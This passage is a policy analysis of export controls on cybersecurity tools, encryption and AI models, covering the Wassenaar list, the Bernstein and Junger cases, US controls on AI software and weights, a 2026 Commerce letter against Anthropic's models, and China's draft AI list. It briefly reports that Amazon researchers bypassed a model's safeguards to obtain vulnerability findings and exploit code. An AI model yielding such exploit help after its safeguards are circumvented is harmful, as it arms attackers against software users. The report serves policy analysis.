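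The exemption covers information but not tools, so penetration-testing products stayed on the list. The United States addressed them in its 2021 rule through a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters who meet its conditions export without individual licences.

Under that rule, an American company could sell a listed penetration-testing product to a software company in Germany or a private company in Saudi Arabia without applying for a licence. It would need a licence to sell to a Saudi ministry, because the exception excludes government buyers in many countries. For China, the exception also excludes most private buyers, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies may still receive the product. The exception never covers sales to the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. It also doesn't apply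 in any country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product on systems without their owner's permission.

That last condition made consent part of the rule. It adds a purpose clause to a technical list, so the seller must consider what the buyer intends, which a technical description cannot capture.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to produce 170 new licence applications a year, only 50 of them from the new entries, which included those for intrusion-software tools. The estimate is rough because the bureau had no trade figures for those entries and extrapolated from total exports of telecommunications and computing services. Even so, the intrusion-software entries now seemed likely to affect very few foreign sales, whereas in 2015 they had seemed likely to require a licence for almost all of them.

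The interim rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Arrangement adopted the entry, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*. In May 2022 the bureau issued a final version, which added the same condition about unauthorised use to the separate exception for encryption products, since exporters might otherwise have used that exception to avoid the condition.

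### Whether it restrained spyware

The evidence is limited because governments publish few of their licensing decisions and nobody has a reliable count of spyware sales before and after 2013. Individual cases offer conflicting evidence.

Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, in 2016 and required separate approval for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Türkiye without a licence. Both cases depended on a licensing duty that the 2013 entry helped create.

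A licensing requirement does not prevent a sale that the government is willing to approve. Greece confirmed in 2022 that it had licensed the export of the Predator spyware to Madagascar. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is based in Israel, which is outside the Arrangement and licenses such exports under its own law. When the United States acted against NSO in November 2021, it blacklisted the company instead of relying on a description of its software.

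Supporters of controls on surveillance exports can reply that the licensing authorities are responsible for these failures. A licence application at least forces a company to name its customer in advance and makes a government answerable for the sale. The European Commission (2016) argued that controls on surveillance technology would help protect human rights worldwide. In 2021 the EU added a purpose clause for unlisted surveillance products, which requires an exporter to get a licence if the authorities warn that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human-rights violations.

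This defence is reasonable but limited, and it implies that the list does little by itself. The entry gave willing governments a legal tool, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the spyware trade as a whole.

### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

The 2017 fix needed the consent of every member, including Russia. Unanimous consent has been much harder to get since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the list.

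Members still make routine updates to the Arrangement's control lists. At the December 2025 plenary, they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. But more important technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips, have been blocked from the lists, so governments have added them to their own.

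The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and Britain all introduced such controls within about two years, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. The EU followed on 15 November 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*, the update was the first to include items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed. These items have their own "500 series" of entry numbers to distinguish them from those the regimes had agreed.

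To take this step, the European Commission (2025) relied on its power to list items that EU countries had committed to control as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even though the Arrangement had not yet added them to its list. According to *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a report by the trade journal WorldECR on a European Parliament briefing, the Commission believes it cannot otherwise impose uniform export controls independently of the multilateral regimes, except on surveillance products.

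More than half of EU countries have extra controls of their own beyond the common list. The Commission worries about "forum shopping", in which a company moves an item to an EU country that doesn't control it and exports it from there. In early 2024, American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia from the Arrangement or continuing without it, an idea that WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member in December 2025.

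Even changes that everyone accepts take a long time to reach national law. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces some of the changes made in November 2025 back to the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, more than 11 months earlier. With a similar delay, an international list of training environments would have to describe broad types that change slowly.

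Under a consensus rule, an expiry date meant to keep a list of training environments up to date would also give every member a second veto over the entry. The 2022 Wassenaar list contains one example, an entry on gas-turbine technology that was valid only until the end of 2024 and needed unanimous consent for renewal, so any member could end the control by withholding its agreement. An expiry date would be safer in a national list, where a regulator could renew or rewrite the entry on its own authority.

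## How encryption controls turned from licensing into reporting

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like a training environment, it is a set of files that anyone can copy, so US controls on it are the closest historical test of a rule for training environments. For decades the United States required a licence to export strong encryption. It dropped most of that requirement in 2000 and has since mainly asked exporters to report what they sell.

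### Munitions and key lengths

Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as tanks and fighter jets. The controls were meant to protect American eavesdropping. In evidence quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on the controls, a State Department official warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications. When President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, the licensing policy stayed largely the same, according to the government's brief in the same case, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

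Officials used the length of the key to tell weak encryption from strong. A key is a number, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. Each added bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys. An exporter could read the key length off a product's specification, so this threshold was about as clear as a threshold for software can be.

| Key length | Place in the American rules | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
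|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | From 1992, quick approval for mass-market software | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | From 1997, allowed for companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys; from the end of 1998, for most exporters | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | From 2000, lighter rules for mass-market software | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |

The last column uses the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. That July, the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Less than six months later, the government opened 56-bit exports to most buyers. Volunteers who pooled their computers broke a 64-bit key in 2002.

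The protection a key offers depends on the speed of the attacker's computer, so the encryption that each new limit allowed for export was already weak or soon would be. By then, Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys in the United States. The 64-bit figure outlasted any purpose it had and still appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule that revised the encryption controls. A limit of 100 steps without human approval, as in the invented rule for training environments, would become outdated just as quickly, because models keep getting better at long tasks.

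### Code on paper

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the program text that programmers write and read, as a book. Export controls applied to the code on a disk but not on paper. In 1997 PGP's supporters took a printed copy of a newer version, more than 6,000 pages long, to Europe, where volunteers scanned it, corrected the scanning errors and released a working program. The Commerce Department had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop the PGP books.

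Licensing had much more effect on companies. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit encryption and everyone else a version with 40-bit encryption. Foreign firms were free to sell stronger encryption, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The large AI laboratories are more like Netscape than Zimmermann, since they have customers and offices to lose. They would probably comply with a rule on training environments even if no one else did.

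### What the courts decided about source code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the source code, an academic paper about the method and instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein sued.

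Snuffle was partly a protest against the control list. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, common routines that turn any input into a short code from which nobody can work out the original. Snuffle's source code, which filled less than four printed pages, showed how to turn such a function into an encryption system, so anyone could make a controlled item from an uncontrolled one. Training environments pose the same problem, because they are often built from ordinary public code that no sensible list would include.

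In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The rules gave officials unlimited discretion over whether to allow publication. They also lacked procedural safeguards. The 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

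The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive and took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, and that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it and had no interest in its ideas.

The court withdrew the ruling less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The government loosened its regulations in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. The judge found in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had no injury concrete enough to sue over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. OODA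 Loop's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* reports that the case ended only after the government gave assurances that it would not enforce parts of the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website to show students how computers work. In 1997, the Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted were on the control list. It also ruled that a textbook chapter containing encryption code could leave the country in print, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it included listed software. A trial court upheld the rules, reasoning that source code's function outweighs its expressive content.

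In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess a regulation, and that national security can outweigh free speech interests. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules were valid, and told the trial court to consider the amended version. Junger settled rather than risk the victory, according to a personal account that LinuxSecurity reposted as *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*.

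The Junger ruling therefore still stands, but the better-known Bernstein ruling has no force as precedent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates after the encryption suits settled that governments can control intangible code. The regulations do control it, but neither appeals court left a final ruling on whether those controls were constitutional.

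In January 2000, Bernstein's lawyers objected to the new duty to report published code, pointing out that nobody had to notify officials about code printed on paper. The case ended before any court ruled on whether the government may require such reports. An AI developer could make a similar objection to declaring its training environments, but it would probably have a weaker case than Bernstein had against licensing, because a reporting duty does not forbid or delay publication.

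### Reports instead of licences

Under the rules of January 2000, a company could export encryption of any key length to most private buyers after a one-time technical review. It sent officials a classification request describing the product and waited up to 30 days. If anyone could download a program's source code, its developer only had to email officials the web address. Many companies also had to report their sales twice a year.

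In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped both the 30-day wait and the sales reports for less sensitive products. Companies instead registered with the bureau, exported immediately, and filed an annual self-classification report, so called because the exporter decides which entry on the control list fits its product. The bureau abolished the registration step in 2016.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual self-classification* sets out the report as a spreadsheet with 12 columns. Six identify the product by name, model number, manufacturer, control-list number, type of authorisation and type of item. Four give contact details for the person who files the report. The last two record, for the company as a whole, whether any of its reported products contain foreign encryption components and where it manufactures abroad. A company lists each product once, for the year in which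 it classified the product, and files by 1 February of the following year. If nothing has changed since the last report, the company can say so by email.

One copy goes to the bureau and another to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

Suppose a company sells software that encrypts the links between a bank's branches. The software's row in the spreadsheet gives its name, maker and control-list number, 5D002. The row does not identify the encryption method, the customers or even the key length, which had been the central issue of the 1990s. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the report need not give the volume of exports either.

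### What the government gave up in 2021

In March 2021 the bureau stopped requiring annual reports for most mass-market products and email notices for most published source code. Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption* explains that, before the change, code posted online often stayed under export control until its author sent the email. A volunteer who published a program could break export law just by forgetting to send it.

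The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 80 percent fewer emails and 60 percent fewer annual reports. It calculated the 60 percent figure by multiplying the share of reports that listed only mass-market products (75 percent) by its estimate of the share of products in those reports that used standard encryption methods (80 percent).

The duties that remained apply mostly to specialised or unusual products:

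- Companies still report products that are not sold on the mass market, such as the bank software. They also report mass-market components such as chips, which had previously needed a classification request.
- A classification request and a 30-day wait still apply to most cryptographic libraries (packages of encryption code that other programs use) and to anything with "non-standard cryptography", meaning methods that are proprietary or unpublished.
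- Authors who publish source code that uses non-standard cryptography must still email its web address or a copy to officials.
- Sellers of some sensitive products still report their sales twice a year, and still need licences for some foreign government customers.

The annual report was still in the regulations in August 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*.

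The email rule accommodates software that changes often. Authors who have given officials a web address don't have to report later changes to the code there, only a change of address. Those who sent a copy of the code instead must send a new one whenever they change how the encryption works. A public hub of training environments could register its address in the same way and keep adding environments. For a laboratory's private environments, the equivalent would be giving officials standing access to its internal store, which is a much larger demand than an email.

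### Whether the reports achieved anything

The government spends very little to get a directory of companies that export encryption, with a contact for each. The NSA can use it to choose which products to study. Classification requests are probably more useful because they provide technical details of unfamiliar methods before most sales begin.

The government has much less assurance that the directory is correct or complete. Companies classify their own products, and the encryption rules do not provide for routine inspections. Exporters must keep records for five years and produce them on request, but the bureau needs a reason to request them. It learned from Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary, that the company had exported encryption software without the required licences, some of it to government customers in China and Russia. Wind River agreed in 2014 to pay $750,000 for the violations.

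There appears to be no public evidence that an annual report has ever led to an intelligence success or exposed an illegal sale. Such evidence might well be secret. But in 2021 the bureau stopped requiring more than half of the reports and maintained that the rules would still meet national security objectives, which suggests that most of the reports had little value.

The reports plausibly made it politically possible to end most licensing in 2000, since the government could relax the controls and still know something about the market. That would be a modest achievement, though, and the reports did nothing to keep strong encryption from anyone.

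A similar report on training environments might be more useful, because far fewer companies train leading AI agents than sell encryption, and most of their names are already known. The 12 columns would need to change, because a regulator would learn much more from what the grader rewards and how long the model works without supervision than from the name of an environment and its maker. Without inspections, though, the regulator would probably learn of an omitted environment only if an employee reported it or the laboratory confessed, as Wind River did.

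## Three American attempts to control AI software

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects the encryption reports, has also tried to control AI software directly. In January 2020 it listed a narrow type of program for training neural networks. In January 2025 it listed the weights of the largest AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, of which the bureau is part, sent one company a letter naming two models instead of adding to a list. All three were export controls, so a developer did not have to report what it built and used in the United States.

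### The 2020 entry on satellite images

The bureau gave the first entry the number 0D521. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial images such as satellite photographs. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada if the program did all of the following:

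1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects in images, to collect examples with and without the object of interest.
2. It made the examples of the object more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network to detect the object from these examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

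Suppose a company sells a program for finding trucks in satellite photographs. An analyst draws boxes around some trucks, and around some sheds that look like trucks. The program resizes the truck pictures, evens out their colours and turns them to face the same way. It then trains a network on the examples and uses it to search new photographs for trucks. The program meets all four conditions, so the company needs a licence to sell it in Germany.

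If the company removes the colour adjustment, the program no longer meets the second condition and needs no licence under the entry, though it may find trucks almost as well. A program that reads its examples from a file of labelled images, with no interface for marking them, fails the first condition. One that trains the network but leaves searching to a separate product fails the fourth. The family entries in the chemical schedules are much harder to avoid this way.

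The entry could also be read broadly. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) pointed out that the regulations did not define "geospatial", which might cover the laser sensors on cars or security cameras on rooftops. The meaning of "rotational pattern" was also unclear. If it only meant recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software might qualify. An exporter could therefore be sure that the entry did not cover a program that plainly lacked one of the four features, but might struggle to tell whether it covered a program that appeared to have all four.

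Entry 0D521 was the first American dual-use control written explicitly for a kind of AI software, according to Akin Gump. It is probably the closest precedent in subject matter for listing training environments, because it covered the software that trains a network but not the trained network itself. The resemblance is limited, since the network learned from labeled examples and did not act in an environment. But the entry shows that officials can describe training software by what it does, without naming a product.

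The bureau put the software in a temporary series it created in 2012 for items that seem to need control but have no permanent entry yet. A listing lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. A longer extension requires a senior official to decide that national security or foreign policy justifies it, and the bureau must publish that decision. Otherwise the item moves to a permanent entry or drops to EAR99, the lowest level of control, at which most exports need no licence.

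The government made its proposal within the first year, but the pandemic delayed discussion of it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 and lacked time to discuss the proposal properly in 2021. The bureau used both extensions, which took the control to its three-year limit.

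According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the software would drop to EAR99 on 6 January 2023. The control appears to have lapsed then. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, shows no amendment after January 2022, and the bureau could not have extended the control further without publishing an amendment. That copy still includes the expired entry, which could easily mislead an exporter who missed the date column.

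There is no public evidence that the control had any effect in its three years. No licence refusal or penalty under it seems to be on record, and the bureau had not expected a material increase in paperwork. Some companies may have dropped a sale or a feature without telling anyone. The bureau never explained publicly what danger had made the control urgent, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger had passed by 2023 or the government ran out of time.

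### The 2025 entry on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security next tried to control trained models. In January 2025 it created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy of it, so the weights are the part most worth stealing. The entry was part of a much larger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly limited exports of AI chips.

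The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1 trillion weights, all used on every token, would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and no one has to interpret a phrase like "rotational pattern".

Two exemptions narrowed the entry, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

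The second exemption widened as published models improved. Suppose an American company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a foreign company later published the weights of a better one. The American model would drop out of the entry without any official having to act. The key-length limits on encryption did not adjust automatically in this way. The drawback is that the entry relied on a judgement about which model was more powerful, as well as on a precise number of operations. That judgement can be difficult, because two models can easily rank differently at mathematics and at programming.

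The exemption for published weights had the same awkward result as the Wassenaar exemption for published software. A company could need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. The bureau had a reasonable case for the exemption, since controlling a file that anyone can download achieves little, but publishing weights is also the one kind of transfer that nobody can undo.

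The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also extended the control to weights produced abroad with chips subject to American rules. It let approved data centres fine-tune a listed model, which means training it further, with up to 25 percent of the operations used for the original. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be trained with another 5 × 10^25, enough for a great deal of agentic training.

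Data centres that stored listed weights would also have had to limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator would have had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface. The six-month limit is about 63 kilobytes a second for 1 terabyte of weights, but only about 63 bytes a second for a 1-gigabyte training environment, which is too slow for most work. A guard has some time to notice the theft of a large file, but most training environments are too small to offer that protection.

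Developers never had to comply with any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on companies and to the treatment of dozens of countries as second-tier partners. It did not discuss model weights, so the rescission is poor evidence that a compute threshold for weights had failed or would have failed.

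The rescission was also incomplete. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only begun the process and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until new rulemaking was complete, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, a year after the announcement, U.S. regulations still contained a control on model weights, which officials were under orders to ignore.

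### The letter of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they had permanent residence or a similar protected status. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce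 Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a company that sued over the letter. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone, including its American customers.

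Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau inform a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

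Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear could justify a ban on sales to those countries, but it is harder to see how it justified one that also covered a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this power against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

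The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks compared the result of bypassing the safeguards to a working cyber weapon.

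Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested on the same tasks, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back on sale, but Amazon and the government could check these specific claims. The department published no evaluation of its own.

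In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by the same standard, and what would get the restriction lifted. A published entry on a control list would have answered much of this.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to entities named in an annex to a second letter. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

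As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto types a question and a model in Virginia answers it, the weights stay in Virginia. The main legal question about the letter is whether anything has been exported, and there are several possible answers.

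Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the weights are the easiest part to treat as a controlled item. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

A second approach is to treat the model's answers as the export. American export rules cover technology as well as products, so if a model explains how to build a controlled tool for breaking into computers, the explanation might be covered too. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, and it is probably the government's best theory for a small number of dangerous answers. It is a much weaker basis for banning every answer, including recipes and tax advice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter named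 the models but did not mention particular outputs or identify any controlled item they would help to make.

The broadest approach treats access itself as the export, which conflicted with the department's own past decisions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In a 2016 rule it explained that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

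The department could reply that AI models differ from older software because of distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, which makes the argument awkward for Anthropic to dismiss. A successful distiller obtains something of value that used to stay on the server. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules tolerate a similar risk, the reverse engineering of object code.

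In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The bill is some evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about existing powers.

On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about access, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued that no entry on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). The company dropped the case once the controls ended (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The encryption cases of Bernstein and Junger also ended without a final answer.

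The same question would arise for training environments under any export rule. A company could keep an office simulation on its own servers and let a foreign laboratory's model work in it over the internet. The laboratory would benefit from the training without receiving the files. A duty to declare environments could avoid this problem by applying to anyone who trains a model in a listed environment, wherever the files are.

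### A description, a number and a name

The three controls identified their targets in different ways, which affected how quickly each could take effect and how easily a company could escape it.

| | Entry 0D521 | Entry 4E091 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identified the item | Four technical features | Training compute, then a comparison with the best open model | The names of two models |
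| Who could read the rule | Everyone | Everyone | Anthropic, until the press obtained the letter |
| Time between notice and duty | None | About four months | Roughly 90 minutes |
| A simple way out | Remove one feature | Publish the weights | Negotiate |
| Time in effect | Three years | None | 18 days |

Only the letter had an effect that outsiders could see. It worked because Anthropic was a large company that could not risk criminal charges and because the models ran on servers it controlled. It would not have affected weights that people had already downloaded. It also did not cover other companies' models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things. A description or a threshold would at least have applied to those companies on the same terms.

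The bureau could send the letter quickly partly because it skipped review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. A government needs some way to act within hours in an emergency. But a letter with no expiry date has to end by negotiation, whereas entry 0D521 expired when nobody renewed it.

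In negotiations, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and give officials early access to some future models, which neither list entry had required. These promises are closer to a declaration duty than to an export licence. They bind only Anthropic, but the threat behind them extends to other companies. Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary programme for sharing models before release.

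The methods could also work in sequence. Mayer Brown suggests that after the government identifies the technical features that concern it, the bureau could publish them in the temporary series that once held entry 0D521. Officials would then have up to three years to test the wording before making it permanent. A temporary entry could also suit training environments.

A letter would be much less useful for training environments, because officials can only name an item they already know about. They knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had launched it publicly and Amazon's researchers had tested it. Developers don't release private training environments, and outsiders rarely get to test them. A regulator would need declarations to learn which environments existed before it could name any in a letter.

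## China's 2026 draft list of model and agent technologies

Four months after the American letter to Anthropic, China proposed export controls on AI models and agents. Its draft list describes them by size, world ranking and measured performance, and includes numerical thresholds for what an agent can do, which the American controls did not have. A registration duty took effect on the day the draft appeared, so Chinese exporters must already report transfers of these technologies while the list is still a draft.

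### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's commerce and science ministries issued *Announcement No. 48* (2026) on 16 October. They proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technology: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of these and restrict the other 26, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson's answers republished by the state news agency Xinhua. Companies need a licence to export restricted technology. The public had until 15 November to comment.

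The registration duty runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on the commerce ministry's online system before it exports any technology in the draft, and the duty extends to exports that were already under way. Four events trigger it:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
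- A foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
- The ministry demands registration in some other case.

A company in Hangzhou that wants to license its agent-planning software to a firm in Malaysia must first report both companies' details, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. If it exports several technologies to the same firm at once, it can report them on one form. American encryption exporters file a similarly short report, but it omits the customer and isn't due until the following year.

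The third trigger covers the sale of a company even if no file crosses a border. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese agent developer that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

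*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that registration is not a licence, but the first registrations look a little like licences. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a 22 October post from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The post said that the two AI companies had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed registration for some of its models. The announcement's rules on registration contain no approval step, so either the post was loosely worded or officials treat a completed form as permission.

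A regulator of training environments could also start with registration under a draft list. It would learn which items developers report and how they interpret the wording before making the list permanent. China's ministries have not given this as their reason, but they will presumably look at the registrations before they finalize their list.

### Three thresholds for models

Token Runner went through the announcement's annex item by item, and its figures for models match Rong's. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

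- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- Its capabilities rank in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure is the same as in the American control on model weights. An outsider with only the finished model cannot check it. The parameter count is much easier to check, because anyone with the model's files can work it out in minutes.

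The two thresholds can classify the same model differently because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. A model that uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion would need more than 300 trillion tokens. The parameter threshold therefore covers some models whose training compute is far below the compute threshold. A company could also avoid the parameter threshold by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

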